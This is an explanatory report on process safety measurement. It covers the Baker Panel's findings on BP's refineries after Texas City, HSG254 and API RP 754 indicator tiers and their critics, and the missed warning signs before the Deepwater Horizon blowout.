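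Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. At Cherry Point, only 5% of maintenance workers disagreed that managers' actions showed a commitment to process safety, but 41% agreed that process safety came second to production in their own work group. Both could be true, because the first statement is about management and the second is about colleagues. But people also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content, and some may have misread the second statement, where agreement was the unfavorable answer. Comparing refineries' answers to the same statement is more reliable than comparing answers to different statements.

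The survey can't show whether a poor safety culture causes explosions. It took place 14 months after the Texas City explosion and covered five refineries, of which only Texas City had suffered a disaster on this scale. Yet Toledo's operators were more negative than Texas City's on all four statements in the table.

### Injury rates and false confidence

The Panel's central finding was that falling injury rates had given BP's executives a "false sense of confidence" about process safety. The executives realized only after the explosion that these rates were a poor measure of the risk of another one.

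The Panel thought BP's attention to personal safety was understandable. American employers had to report injuries to OSHA, and oil companies compared their rates with one another, while no similar figures existed for process safety. Vehicle accidents were also the leading cause of death in BP's operations. In 2003 they accounted for 70% of deaths among its employees and contractors, and BP responded with a company-wide driving standard. But the Panel criticized BP for giving almost no attention to process safety as well.

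Before 2006, the only safety measure in the performance contract of BP's head of refining and marketing was the rate of injuries that kept people off work. Some refineries also paid bonuses for finishing maintenance shutdowns on schedule, which could encourage workers to take risks with the equipment. After the explosion, the refineries adopted a new bonus measure called "Great Days", which most of them defined as days without a safety, environmental or community incident. A safety incident still meant a recordable injury, so the Panel rejected Great Days as a measure of process safety.

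### Leadership, trust and overload

BP's leaders had given refinery workers little reason to think that process safety was a priority. Only one of the company's 18 official "Group values" concerned health and safety, and none of its four "Brand values" did. The chief executive, John Browne, spoke often and passionately about climate change but had made few statements about process safety. The Panel believed that similar leadership on process safety would probably have made the refineries safer, which is plausible but hard to test. BP also had no senior executive dedicated to process safety in refining, and the experts scattered around the company had little influence on major decisions.

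Frequent changes of plant manager at Texas City and elsewhere made it harder for workers to trust what they were told. At Toledo, workers said each new manager arrived with different priorities, and many believed that BP used the refinery as a training ground.

The Panel called trust the most important factor in a good process safety culture, because managers can learn only from problems that people report. Many hourly workers at Texas City and Toledo, and some at Whiting, feared blame or retaliation for reporting incidents. BP had an anonymous hotline run by an outside company, but most of the hourly workers interviewed had never heard of it, and others doubted that it was anonymous. The hotline received two process safety concerns from the five refineries in 2005. Without the interviews, this number might have suggested that the refineries had few problems.

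The Panel concluded that BP's system probably led to underreporting of incidents and near misses. Underreporting is especially harmful to a safety indicator because it can make the worst refinery look best. In the survey, only 47% of Texas City employees in jobs close to process hazards disagreed that workers don't bother to report minor incidents, compared with 77% at Cherry Point. If both refineries had reported the same number of near misses, more would probably have occurred at Texas City.

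BP's head office had also given the refineries more safety work than they could handle. Each new company program required plans, analyses and progress reports, but the refineries usually got no extra money or advice on what to do first. Refinery managers complained of "unfunded mandates". Some of the programs were meant to improve process safety, but together they took time away from it.

In the first half of 2006, the ten hourly workers with the most overtime at Whiting worked between 83% and 127% more than their standard hours. At 127%, someone with a standard 40-hour week would work about 91 hours a week. The Panel considered these hours excessive and dangerous, though it had heard little to connect any particular accident with fatigue.

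### Overdue inspections and weak audits

The consultants found that BP's refineries did not always follow the company's own rules on inspecting equipment, testing critical alarms and emergency shutdown devices, and investigating near misses. BP often fixed problems promptly, but auditors kept reporting some of the same faults, particularly overdue inspections and tests, which suggested that the refineries weren't correcting the underlying causes.

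The Panel was concerned about the auditors' qualifications, the scope of the audits and BP's reliance on its own staff. It also criticized audits that mainly checked whether a refinery had the management systems the law required. A refinery could pass with an inspection program that existed on paper but did little to keep its pipes from failing. The auditors didn't appear to check whether those systems worked or how the refinery compared with the best in the industry.

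### Cherry Point and the other refineries

Safety culture differed greatly among the five refineries. It was strongest at Cherry Point and generally good at Carson. Both refineries had belonged to ARCO, an American oil company, before BP acquired it, and workers at both gave BP little credit for their safety culture.

Cherry Point was a fairly small refinery in a remote part of Washington State, where managers and workers lived in the same community and often socialized. A safety committee of 60 volunteers, including hourly workers, contractors and managers, met for a full day every month. Its budget started at $500,000, and the refinery later raised it to $750,000. Cherry Point was the only one of the five without a union, but the Panel did not think this explained its success. Carson, which had a union, also had good relations between workers and managers.

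But Cherry Point was overconfident. The consultants found that it had extended the time between relief valve tests beyond what its own procedure allowed. Some managers quickly rejected this criticism, even though BP's auditors had raised similar concerns in 2002. The Panel worried that the refinery's pride in its safety culture made it less willing to listen to outsiders.

Toledo had a weak safety culture, with poor morale and deep mistrust between managers, unionized workers and contractors. Many workers believed that BP had slashed the maintenance budget. Managers denied this, and documents showed that the budget had risen since 2002. The workers may still have been right that the refinery needed more money, since a third of operations managers also considered funding for process safety programs inadequate.

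At Whiting, workers took pride in keeping an old refinery running with limited money, and some admitted to departing from procedures to finish jobs faster. Relations between unionized maintenance workers and contractors were so bad that union members refused to work in mixed crews. But most people thought the culture was improving, and only 9% of operators disagreed that the refinery encouraged people to raise process safety concerns. Whiting was also where the consultants found the rupture disks under pressure. Asking workers about a refinery's culture can give a very different impression from checking its equipment.

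Texas City had long had the worst culture of the five, but the Panel believed it was improving. BP had shut the whole refinery in September 2005 as Hurricane Rita approached, and began restarting it six months later, after inspecting the equipment unit by unit. Managers said they now delayed startups over problems they would once have ignored. Much of the evidence of improvement came from managers, because the Panel's staff had interviewed hourly workers before the restart began. However, a culture expert whom BP had hired under its OSHA settlement also saw a change. In the May survey, Texas City's results were still below the five-refinery average on 62 of the 65 statements.

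### Did BP withhold money for safety?

Annual maintenance spending at Texas City fell by 41% between 1992 and 1999, mostly under Amoco, and BP then asked for further cuts. Spending rose from 2002, but the Panel thought BP had been too slow to make up for the years of low spending. It couldn't determine whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money for safety. The head of refining said he knew of no case in which BP had refused to pay to fix a known safety problem, but he acknowledged that some refineries had received too little investment.

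Perhaps plant managers hadn't noticed what their refineries needed, or had asked for less because they thought their superiors wanted lower budgets. The Panel couldn't tell, because it hadn't seen the detailed budget requests and most of the managers from those years had moved on. BP also had no separate budget category for safety and generally couldn't say how much it spent on process safety or how many people worked on it, so its board would have had trouble noticing a cut in safety spending.

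The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) had already put part of the blame on corporate cost-cutting in its preliminary findings of October 2006. This doesn't contradict the Panel, which was asking about intent. BP's executives could have made the refinery more dangerous by cutting its budget without meaning to or realizing it. The CSB's conclusion is more useful for preventing accidents, because an underfunded inspection program is dangerous whatever the executives intended.

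The Panel also warned against treating spending as an indicator of safety. The refineries with the most reliable equipment often didn't spend the most on maintenance.

### The ten recommendations

The first six recommendations were about management. The Panel asked BP's leaders to set goals for process safety and back them with action, to manage process risks through a single system, and to make sure everyone from executives to contractors understood those risks. It also asked BP to build trust at each refinery, hold managers accountable for process safety, and give them better expert support. After the explosion, BP had fired three hourly workers and three low-level supervisors, but the Panel saw little evidence that refining executives had faced consequences beyond smaller bonuses.

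The Panel's seventh recommendation was that BP develop a set of leading and lagging indicators for refinery managers, executives and the board to use. The Panel also wanted BP to help develop common indicators for the refining and chemical industries. The American Petroleum Institute later published such indicators as API RP 754. Common indicators would make it easier to compare companies. The Panel couldn't say whether BP's process safety was better or worse than its competitors' because companies measured it differently.

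The Panel favored tracking the completion of action items from process safety audits, which BP already used in setting refinery bonuses. Texas City's nonexistent drill program shows the danger of paying people to complete these items. The Panel's eighth recommendation, for better audits, could help if auditors checked whether the corrections had worked.

In its ninth recommendation, the Panel asked BP's board to make sure that the company followed the other nine. The board was to hire an independent monitor to report to it annually for at least five years, and to publish reports on BP's progress and its process safety performance. In the tenth, the Panel called on BP to become an industry leader in process safety.

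BP said it had already begun to make changes and would plan more after studying the report, according to Processing Magazine's *BP Acts on Advice of Safety Review Panel* (2007). In May 2007 its board appointed L. Duane Wilson as the monitor, according to Process Instrumentation's *BP Names Ind. Expert to Review Safety Systems* (2007). Wilson, a retired ConocoPhillips executive, had been a member of the Panel, so he already knew the refineries and understood the recommendations. He was also less likely than a newcomer to conclude that one of the recommendations was a mistake. His task was to track whether BP carried them out, which is different from measuring whether its refineries were becoming safer.

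The same distinction applies to the records of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which has successfully closed 25 of the 26 recommendations from its Texas City investigation, including all 12 addressed to BP. The remaining one is addressed to OSHA.

### How other companies responded

The Panel also wanted other companies to learn from its report. In April 2007 the Department of Energy (2007) passed the report's lessons on to its own facilities. Two years later, *The impact of the BP baker report* (Rodríguez, Payne and colleagues, 2011) surveyed subscribers to a process safety mailing list at Texas A&M University. Of the 384 respondents, 331 had read at least part of the Panel's report. Of these, 81% agreed with its findings, and 63% thought at least three-quarters of the findings applied to other plants.

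These figures probably overstate the report's influence. Only 8% of subscribers responded, and people who join a process safety mailing list are more likely than most to read such a report and agree with it. Almost two-thirds of the readers said they were already well aware of the difference between personal and process safety before the explosion.

Fewer companies had used the Panel's questionnaire. Among readers who worked for processing companies, 39% said their employer had used at least some of the questions, but only 8% said their employer had used them all unchanged. 35% said their employer hadn't used the questionnaire, and the rest didn't know. The most common specific reasons for not using it were that the questions seemed irrelevant to the company and that people doubted the benefits.

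Rodríguez and colleagues also found that insiders and outsiders viewed contractors differently. Of the company employees who answered the question, 14% thought that contractors at their own company cared more about deadlines than about working safely. Among consultants and government employees, 49% thought the same of contractors in general.

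## The UK guide HSG254 and the US standard API RP 754

Britain's HSE had already published a guide to choosing safety indicators when the Baker Panel called for better ones in 2007. HSE wrote the 2006 guide, known as HSG254, with the Chemical Industries Association, a British trade body, after investigating the failures at Grangemouth. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's main trade association, followed in 2010 with Recommended Practice 754 (API RP 754).

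HSG254 is a method for managers to work out what could go wrong at their own plant and choose measurements to match. API RP 754 is mostly a set of definitions that let different refineries count the same events in the same way. It is hard to tailor measurements to one plant and also compare them across refineries, because measurements that suit one plant's hazards may mean little at another. Much of the argument over API RP 754 comes from this difficulty.

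### Choosing indicators with HSG254

HSE divides the work into six steps:

1. Appoint someone to lead the work, and involve the senior managers who will use the figures.
2. List the accidents that could happen and their immediate causes, such as corrosion or overfilling.
3. List the controls that prevent each accident, decide what each should achieve, and set a lagging indicator that shows whether it did.
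4. Find the parts of each control that must work every time or tend to deteriorate, and set leading indicators for them.
5. Collect the figures and present them simply, if possible on a single sheet.
6. Review the indicators every few years, since new processes or staff cuts may have changed the risks.

In HSG254, a control can be a whole system of work, such as maintenance, staff training or permits for dangerous jobs. HSE calls for both a leading and a lagging indicator for each important control, a rule it names "dual assurance". Its worked example allows one lagging indicator and at most two leading ones per control. HSE wants a short list because busy managers lose interest in long ones, but the example site still ends up with about two dozen indicators.

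Each leading indicator also needs a tolerance, the point at which senior managers must hear about a shortfall. They might require 100% of alarm tests to be on time, or accept some delay. HSE wants the management team to set the tolerance, because the person responsible for the tests has an interest in a lenient one.

For companies with several sites, HSE suggests a system of traffic lights. A red light at one plant can turn the whole site red, and a red site can turn the company red. By contrast, BP's refining division merged its refineries' reports for 2004 and left out Texas City's accidents. Under HSE's system, a large company might be red most of the time, and its executives might stop paying attention. HSE therefore suggests giving more weight to each plant's most important controls as an alternative.

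### An example: instruments and alarms

HSE's example site stores liquid chemicals in 160 tanks, receives them by ship and sends them out by truck. One danger is overfilling a tank, and the site's instruments and alarms are one control against it. They succeed if they correctly show when conditions go beyond safe limits.

HSE considers four lagging indicators and keeps one, the number of safety-critical instruments and alarms that fail to work as designed, whether in use or during a test. The other three count particular results of an instrument failure, such as an overfilled tank, and HSE rejects them because the first indicator covers them all. The two leading indicators are the share of tests done on schedule and the share of repairs to faulty instruments done on schedule.

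Suppose 120 alarm tests are due in three months. Technicians finish 114 of them (95%) on time and find that nine of the tested alarms (8%) don't work. They repair three of the nine by the due date, so the other six would still stay silent in an emergency. A manager who saw only the 95% figure would probably be satisfied, without knowing about the faulty alarms.

HSE includes failed tests in the lagging indicator, which combines what Hopkins calls types B and C. Elsewhere the guide treats the share of equipment that passes inspection as a leading indicator, so Hopkins's complaint about inconsistency is fair. But including failed tests is practical because tests are frequent, and managers can count failures without waiting for a tank to nearly overflow.

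These indicators would have helped at Texas City only if the underlying records were accurate. An indicator based on checklists would have counted the alarm tests as complete because a supervisor signed them off before the startup, although technicians hadn't finished them. The repair of the faulty level gauge might have counted as overdue, but supervisors had postponed it, and a new due date would have made it look on time. Somebody has to check a sample of the records against the equipment to find such errors.

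HSE also advises managers on how to interpret leading and lagging indicators that disagree. If staff do all their tests on time but alarms keep failing, the control probably doesn't work. If the leading indicators are poor but the lagging one is good, HSE concludes that the company is probably measuring the wrong activity. For example, it may be tracking general training for new staff when skill at a particular task matters more.

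The second conclusion is risky. A site that neglects its alarm tests may record no alarm failures for a year only because nobody checked the alarms and no tank got too full. Managers should find out how many chances there were to notice a failure before dropping the leading indicator.

Companies don't have to follow HSG254, though HSE says those that do will normally be doing enough to comply with the law. Each plant picks its own indicators, so nobody can use the results to rank companies.

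### The four tiers of API RP 754

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) wanted such comparisons, and in March 2007 it recommended that API and the United Steelworkers union jointly develop a standard with leading and lagging indicators for nationwide public reporting. CCPS had begun work on common definitions in 2006 and published them in December 2007. API drew on these definitions and on HSG254 for the first edition of RP 754, *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining and Petrochemical Industries* (2010). CCPS later revised its guide to match API's definitions, so a company can use either document to classify an event.

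API RP 754 is voluntary, but a company that adopts it must use indicators in four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 are counts of process safety events, which are losses of primary containment with serious enough consequences, and Tier 1 is for the worst of them. A release of any material, even steam or hot water, can count if it hurts someone. The thresholds below come from the third edition (2021), as set out in API's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022). A release needs to meet only one of a tier's thresholds to qualify for that tier.

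| Consequence | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Injury to an employee or contractor | Death, or an injury that causes days away from work | Any other recordable injury |
| Injury to anyone else | Death or hospital admission | None |
| Community evacuation or order to shelter | Any that officials declare, even as a precaution | None |
| Direct cost of fire or explosion damage | $100,000 or more | $2,500 to $100,000 |
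| Flammable gas released outdoors within an hour | 500 kg or more | 50 to 500 kg |
| Most toxic class of material released outdoors within an hour | 5 kg or more | 0.5 to 5 kg |

Relief valves have a separate rule, because a valve that opens to protect a vessel has worked as intended. API counts the discharge only if it reaches the threshold quantity and has at least one of four effects: liquid falls out of the vapor, the material reaches a potentially unsafe place, people on site have to shelter or leave, or officials act to protect the public, for instance by closing a road. API applies the same test to abnormal emissions from furnace stacks and other sources that have a permit.

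The one-hour limit can change how a leak is classified. In a CCPS example based on the 2016 edition, a pipe leaks ten barrels of gasoline, or about 1,400 kilograms. If the gasoline escapes within an hour, the leak is a Tier 1 event, because the threshold for gasoline is 1,000 kilograms. If it escapes over two weeks, the leak is neither Tier 1 nor Tier 2. The limit makes sense for explosions, since a sudden release is much more likely to form a dangerous cloud. But a leak that nobody stops for two weeks may be better evidence of poor maintenance.

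A company can record the slow leak in Tier 3, which covers events that went some way toward a serious release but stopped short. These include smaller leaks, equipment running outside its safe limits, activations of emergency systems, and inspections that find a pipe or vessel in unacceptable condition. CCPS's examples include a rupture disk installed with its shipping cover still on and a snowplow that grazed a gas line. CCPS also warns that reports of near misses often increase when a company starts collecting them, because people become more willing to report. An early increase can therefore be a good sign.

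Tier 4 measures whether people do the work that keeps a plant safe. Typical indicators are the share of action items closed on time, training completed on schedule, inspections of critical equipment, and emergency drills. CCPS also recommends measuring safety culture. Most of HSG254's leading indicators would belong in Tier 4.

Only Tiers 1 and 2 are meant for nationwide publication. At a CSB hearing in Houston in July 2012, API (2012) explained that companies can be compared only if they use precise, identical definitions. API had written such definitions for Tiers 1 and 2 but left companies to define most of Tiers 3 and 4, because a simple blending plant and a unit that runs at extreme pressure need different protections. Each site must report its results in all four tiers to its employees and their representatives every year, but it has to give its neighbors only a summary of Tiers 1 and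 2.

### The event rate and the severity weighting

Companies turn their counts into rates with almost the same formula as the recordable injury rate:

Tier 1 event rate = (number of Tier 1 events × 200,000) / hours worked

The hours include those of contractors but not those spent on major construction projects. Companies calculate a separate rate for Tier 2.

At the hypothetical refinery from the first section, the injury rate rose when a clerk fell and broke a wrist but not when a tank overflowed one night. If at least 1,000 kilograms of gasoline spilled within an hour, the overflow was a Tier 1 event. With 800,000 working hours, the Tier 1 rate, which the clerk's fall didn't affect, then rose from zero to 1 × 200,000 / 800,000, or 0.25.

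A plain count treats all Tier 1 events as equal, so companies also weight them by severity. CCPS gives each event 1, 3, 9 or 27 points in up to five categories: harm to people, fire damage, quantity released, disruption to the community and environmental damage. An event's total score can range from 1 to 135 points.

If 5,000 kilograms of gasoline escaped the tank's containment wall, the release would be five times the threshold and score 3 points. The severity rate would be 3 × 200,000 / 800,000, or 0.75. If the cloud also exploded, killing two workers and causing $20 million in damage, the event would score 27 points for the deaths, 9 for the damage and 3 for the quantity released. The total of 39 points would give a severity rate of 9.75. The unweighted rate would be 0.25 in both cases.

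BP's injury rate had a similar flaw, since a death counted for no more than a broken wrist. The weighting mostly fixes this, but it caps the score for harm to people at 27 points. Any accident that kills more than one worker gets that score, so the 15 deaths at Texas City would count the same as two.

### Sorting the Texas City records

API RP 754 didn't exist in 2005, but its later rules can be applied to what BP knew. The table uses the 2021 thresholds.

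| Event or record at Texas City | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal fall inside a tower, May 2004 | None | A personal safety accident, with no release reported |
| Burst furnace pipe and fire, March 2004 | 1 | The fire cost $30 million |
| Two workers fatally burned by hot water and steam, September 2004 | 1 | A release killed them |
| Eight serious releases from the stack, 1994 to 2004 | Probably 1 or 2 | Six formed clouds at or near the ground, but the tier depends on the quantity |
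| 607 leaks in 2004 | Mostly 3 | Larger leaks would move up to Tier 1 or 2 |
| Liquid above the gauge's range in 15 of 19 startups | 3 | The tower was running outside safe limits, if BP had set any |
| 79% of process safety action items closed in 2004 | 4 | A measure of safety work |
| Telos survey, January 2005 | 4 | A measure of safety culture |
| Explosion, March 2005 | 1 | Deaths, fire damage and a large release |

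The Tier 1 count alone would have given a warning in 2004, when there were at least two events. BP's managers already knew about both accidents, but they had no headline figure that separated such accidents from falls and cuts. Beside a bad Tier 1 rate, the improving injury rate would have given BP's refining executives a much weaker reason not to intervene.

The Tier 4 records were a broader warning, since the share of action items that the site closed had been falling since 2003. Only the Tier 3 data pointed to the right equipment, because they showed that crews had regularly lost track of the liquid level in this tower during earlier startups.

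API RP 754 might well not have led anyone to those data. Companies choose their own Tier 3 indicators, and nobody at Texas City had set an upper limit for the liquid in the tower, so BP could have followed the standard by counting other things and never looked at the data. HSG254 might have done better because companies using it start by identifying what could go wrong, and overfilling is an obvious risk for a tower. But the team would still have had to choose this unit, which was not on BP's 2003 list of the refinery's 80 worst risks.

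### Four editions

API has changed the thresholds several times, so a Tier 1 event in one year may not be one in another.

| Edition | Fire damage for Tier 1 | Fire damage for Tier 2 | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, April 2010 | $25,000 | $2,500 | Severity weighting optional |
| Second, April 2016 | $100,000 | $2,500 | Lower Tier 1 thresholds for indoor releases |
| Third, 2021 | $100,000 | $2,500 | Severity weighting required |
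| Fourth, August 2026 | Updated for inflation | Updated for inflation | New guidance on fires, explosions and releases |

*Process Safety* (Chemical Processing, 2017), by Kelly Keim of ExxonMobil, vice-chair of the drafting committee, explains the changes in the second edition of API RP 754. The committee thought a $25,000 fire was less serious than the other events in Tier 1, so it moved fires costing between $25,000 and $100,000 to Tier 2. It also lowered the Tier 1 threshold for indoor releases from half the outdoor quantity to a tenth, after computer modeling showed that much smaller quantities could be as dangerous inside a building.

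These changes are reasonable, but they complicate comparisons over time. If a refinery had one $50,000 fire every year, its Tier 1 rate would have fallen to zero when it adopted the second edition, even though nothing at the refinery had changed. For fires, the total of Tiers 1 and 2 is more reliable for comparing those two editions because the lower limit stayed at $2,500.

In 2016 the committee voted against making the severity weighting compulsory. In the third edition, API made it compulsory, added a second international system for classifying chemicals by hazard, and asked for more detail on the causes of each event. The CSB dates the third edition to April 2021, while API's website gives August.

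API (2026) announced the fourth edition on August 6. The new edition adjusts the cost thresholds for Tiers 1 and 2 for inflation, but the announcement doesn't give the new amounts. The Tier 2 change was overdue because the threshold had been $2,500 since 2010, and smaller and smaller fires would have exceeded it as repairs became more expensive. Tiers 3 and 4 remain for internal use, which API still explains by saying that these indicators are unique to each facility.

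### The unions walk out

The CSB had wanted API and the United Steelworkers to lead the work jointly, on a committee that included government, environmental and public interest groups, and scientists. *ANSI / API RP 754* (Keim, 2012) lists the participants in the first edition: 11 refining companies, two chemical companies, five associations, an engineering firm, a university research center, the CSB and three unions. All three unions withdrew on August 4, 2009.

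The United Steelworkers objected that 22 oil companies had one vote each while the unions had three in total (Dittrick, 2009, *USW withdraws from refinery safety talks with API*). Keim's list has fewer companies, but by either count they could easily outvote the unions. The union also said API had excluded environmental and public interest groups.

The two sides also disagreed about substance. The union had proposed that refineries make all their safety failures public, according to IndustriALL's *Steelworkers Say US Oil Industry Tainting Safety-Practice Standards* (2009). It also wanted limits on overtime. API replied that the union was trying to advance its position in contract negotiations. API's example, reported in Occupational Health & Safety's *Steelworkers, API Part Ways on Refinery Fatigue Standard* (2009), was a demand for a numerical target for reducing unfilled shifts. That demand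 was about staffing and fatigue, which belonged to a second standard the same parties were negotiating, so the example doesn't address the complaint about keeping safety failures private.

Three years later, at the Houston hearing, a United Steelworkers representative gave another reason for the disagreement. *Leading and Lagging Indicator Metrics* (Nibarger, 2012) reports that an early draft included a warning that transparency at the national level could be counterproductive, because it would "name & shame" companies and discourage them from taking part. The worry had some basis, since companies were free to ignore the standard. Companies with 92% of American refining capacity did report their 2011 data, but to a trade association, which is much easier than reporting to the public.

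API RP 754 did address one of the union's complaints. The union had pointed out that the industry's injury figures left out contractors, who were the people killed at Texas City. The standard includes contractors' accidents and hours, and the CSB praised it for this.

In its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* on its 2012 decision, the CSB called the committee "far too heavily weighted towards industry representatives" and noted that it had no experts in statistics or epidemiology. The board still voted two to one to rate API's progress acceptable, because API planned to revise the standard soon.

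The CSB closed API's part of the recommendation in October 2022 as an "acceptable alternative action". CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) acknowledges that the drafting committee still lacked the diverse membership the board had asked for, with no regulators, community leaders, environmental groups or scientific specialists. The board accepted that API had invited a wide range of people and couldn't force them to join.

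Five months later the CSB closed the union's part too. The United Steelworkers had left the work on the standard in protest, but CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023) credits it with attending 10 of 11 meetings and calls before it withdrew. Closing a recommendation shows that the board decided to stop pursuing it, but not necessarily that it got what it wanted.

### Too few events

The most serious technical objection is that Tier 1 and Tier 2 events are too rare to reveal much about a single refinery. The CSB hired a statistician to examine this, and *Summary of CSB Evaluation of ANSI/API Recommended Practice 754* (Gomez, 2012) presents the results. A refinery with 2,000 workers could expect one or two Tier 1 events a year, or 0.05 to 0.1 per 100 workers. With so few events, only a large change, such as a doubling of the rate, could be distinguished from chance. About 80% of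 American refineries had fewer than 1,000 employees, so most could expect even fewer events.

One year's count of Tier 1 events is weak evidence of how dangerous a refinery is. Suppose a refinery averages 1.5 such events a year, and they occur independently. It will have none in about 22% of years through luck alone. If the danger doubles, to an average of three events a year, the refinery will still have one event or none in about 20% of years, and its managers could easily believe those were good years.

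This is Hopkins's point about the level of zoom. Gomez accepted that Tiers 1 and 2 might be useful across a whole industry, but said a single site needs to track more frequent events, such as the smaller leaks and alarm failures in Tier 3. In Houston, API similarly described Tiers 3 and 4 as the best source of lessons for a site or company. It added that companies also learn from Tier 1 and 2 events by investigating them and looking for recurring causes.

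This is a good answer for managers, who can see all four tiers. It doesn't help people who live near a refinery, because they can see only the figures that are too sparse to show whether it is getting more dangerous.

### Events that don't count

The United Steelworkers also objected that the definitions leave out some events. Nibarger described a pump motor that caught fire and shut down an entire unit. A new motor cost more than $200,000, but the fire wasn't reportable because no hydrocarbon had escaped. In another case, a pipe leaked 773 pounds of butane and similar materials over 24 hours. That is about 32 pounds an hour, well below the 110 pounds an hour that would make a release of flammable gas a Tier 2 event.

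The union's most striking example came from Texas City, where BP's refinery sent more than 500,000 pounds of hydrocarbons to a flare over 40 days in April and May 2010. Because the flare caused none of the four effects in the rule for relief discharges, the release was neither a Tier 1 nor a Tier 2 event. The union had wanted such releases in a higher, public tier, arguing that a flare is the last line of defense and that several other systems must fail before a refinery needs it.

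API has the better argument about the tier. Counting each use of a flare as a serious leak would penalize companies for using the equipment whose absence made the 2005 explosion possible. Tier 3 already covers demands on safety systems, so it is a sensible place for flaring. But 40 days is a long time for something to be wrong at a refinery, and these rules didn't require the company to tell the public about it.

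### Should the leading indicators be public?

In *Board Concludes American Petroleum Institute Has Made “Acceptable” Progress on Recommendation* (2012), the CSB complained that companies didn't have to publish leading indicators, which it considered more useful for prevention. It wanted regulators, workers and neighbors to be able to compare a refinery with similar ones and with the national average. Publishing Tier 3 and 4 indicators wouldn't allow these comparisons without common definitions.

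API's reply that plants differ too much is only partly convincing. The right safety limits do vary between units, but every refinery has relief valves to test and action items to close. The industry agreed on threshold quantities for hundreds of chemicals, so it could probably agree on when an inspection is overdue.

A stronger argument for keeping the figures private is that publishing them could make them less reliable. Bonuses may have had this effect on Texas City's rate of closed action items, and a refinery would face similar pressure if its rate appeared in a national table. Tier 1 figures are harder to manipulate because a death or an evacuation is difficult to hide. A reasonable compromise would be to publish a few Tier 4 figures that outside auditors have checked.

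Tier 3 depends even more on people's willingness to report. The CSB criticized the first edition for failing to clearly prohibit reprisals against employees who report near misses or insist on corrections. An American occupational health standard already had stronger protections. At refineries like those where the Baker Panel found workers afraid of blame, a low Tier 3 count might simply mean that people were not reporting problems.

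When the CSB closed the recommendation in 2022, it wrote in its summary that API RP 754 identifies leading and lagging indicators for nationwide public reporting. This is true of leading indicators only in the sense that CCPS regards Tier 2 events as a leading indicator of Tier 1 events, since small releases may come before large ones. Overdue inspections, open action items and the other measures that the CSB had in mind in 2012 were still private.

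### Dividing by hours worked

Hours worked are an odd measure of how much danger a refinery contains. If two refineries pose the same danger to their neighbors and each has two Tier 1 events a year, one with 1,000 employees has a rate of 0.2, while a more automated one with 500 employees has a rate of 0.4. A refinery can also lower its rate by bringing in several hundred contractors for routine maintenance, because contractors' hours count unless they are working on major construction.

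API considered other measures, including the amount of oil processed and Dow Chemical's index of fire and explosion hazards. It chose hours because every company already records them, they are somewhat related to the number of people who could be hurt, and they work for many kinds of plant. When the committee reconsidered the choice for the second edition, several years of data showed that hours gave substantially the same results as the alternatives, according to Keim's article in Chemical Processing.

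That settles the matter reasonably well for comparisons between large groups of refineries, but less well for a single refinery that automates work or replaces its staff with contractors. The simplest remedy is to publish the number of events alongside the rate, as CCPS recommends.

### What the public can see

In 2012 API expected to publish industry totals for 2012, results for unnamed companies for 2013, and results for named companies for 2014. Tier 2 results might follow a year later.

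Ten years later, API's guide to reporting described an annual report of combined data, with the total number of events at American refineries. The latest results on API's web page for the standard, *Recommended Practice 754*, are a summary for 2018 to 2022, and the page gives no industry rate. Companies can also publish their own figures. Combined data can show whether refining as a whole is becoming safer, but an industry total for 2004 wouldn't have shown that Texas City, or even BP, had a problem.

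## Deepwater Horizon, 2010: the same mistake on a drilling rig

API published the first edition of RP 754 in April 2010. On April 20, gas from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had hired from Transocean. The explosion and fire killed 11 people and injured 17, and the well caused the largest offshore oil spill in American history.

BP agreed in 2007 to act on the Baker Panel's report, and by 2009 it was counting leaks as well as injuries in the Gulf. But leaks are a poor guide to the risk of a blowout, and neither BP nor Transocean gave much weight to better measurements.

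### Forty-eight minutes

The crew had finished drilling the Macondo well and were getting ready to leave. During drilling, a heavy fluid called mud fills the well, and its weight holds back the oil and gas below. Before the rig could move, the crew had to replace the mud in the upper part of the well with seawater, which is much lighter. Cement at the bottom was then meant to keep the oil and gas out, but it didn't. BP later estimated that oil and gas began entering the well at 8:52 p.m. Nobody on the rig realized this until mud and gas spilled onto the deck at 9:40. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that can close off a well in an emergency, failed to seal the well.

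The most reliable sign of trouble in a well is that more fluid comes out than goes in. Transocean's drillers and a mudlogger, a contractor BP hired to watch the instruments, were both responsible for spotting it. Hopkins (2011), in *The Failure of Monitoring Prior to Blowout*, explains why they missed it. On and off until 9:06, the drillers were emptying another tank into the one that collected mud from the well, so the mudlogger attributed the extra volume to that. At 9:10 the crew began sending the returning fluid directly into the sea, bypassing the mudlogger's flow meter. Hopkins finds that the meter gave a readable sign of trouble for only two minutes between those times, and even that was inconclusive. The mudlogger knew he could stop the job on safety grounds, but he saw no immediate danger.

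### The pressure test and the visitors

The crew thought they had already proved the well was sealed. Earlier that evening they had done a negative pressure test, in which they lowered the pressure inside the well to see whether oil and gas would push in. Pressure built up in the drill pipe, a sign that the well might not be sealed, but not in a narrower pipe called the kill line. The crew and BP's supervisors trusted the kill line reading and declared the test a success.

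The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) concludes that spacer, a fluid crews pump between mud and seawater to keep them apart, had probably plugged the kill line. BP used about twice the normal amount because it had leftover fluids on the rig, and environmental rules allowed it to dump them at sea once they had served as spacer. Dumping them that night also made the flow bypass the mudlogger's meter.

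The crew's written plan for the test didn't specify which readings would count as a failure. An indicator that tracked whether crews did their barrier tests on time would have recorded this test as done, and a count of failed tests would have left it out. Counting failed tests is useful only if someone has decided in advance which results count as failures.

Four senior managers from BP and Transocean were visiting the rig that day. The rig had gone seven years without an injury that kept someone off work, and the managers had come partly to celebrate its low injury rate. They also shared lessons from an injury on another rig. In *Management walk-arounds*, Hopkins argues that managers on such visits too often take safety to mean "slips, trips and falls".

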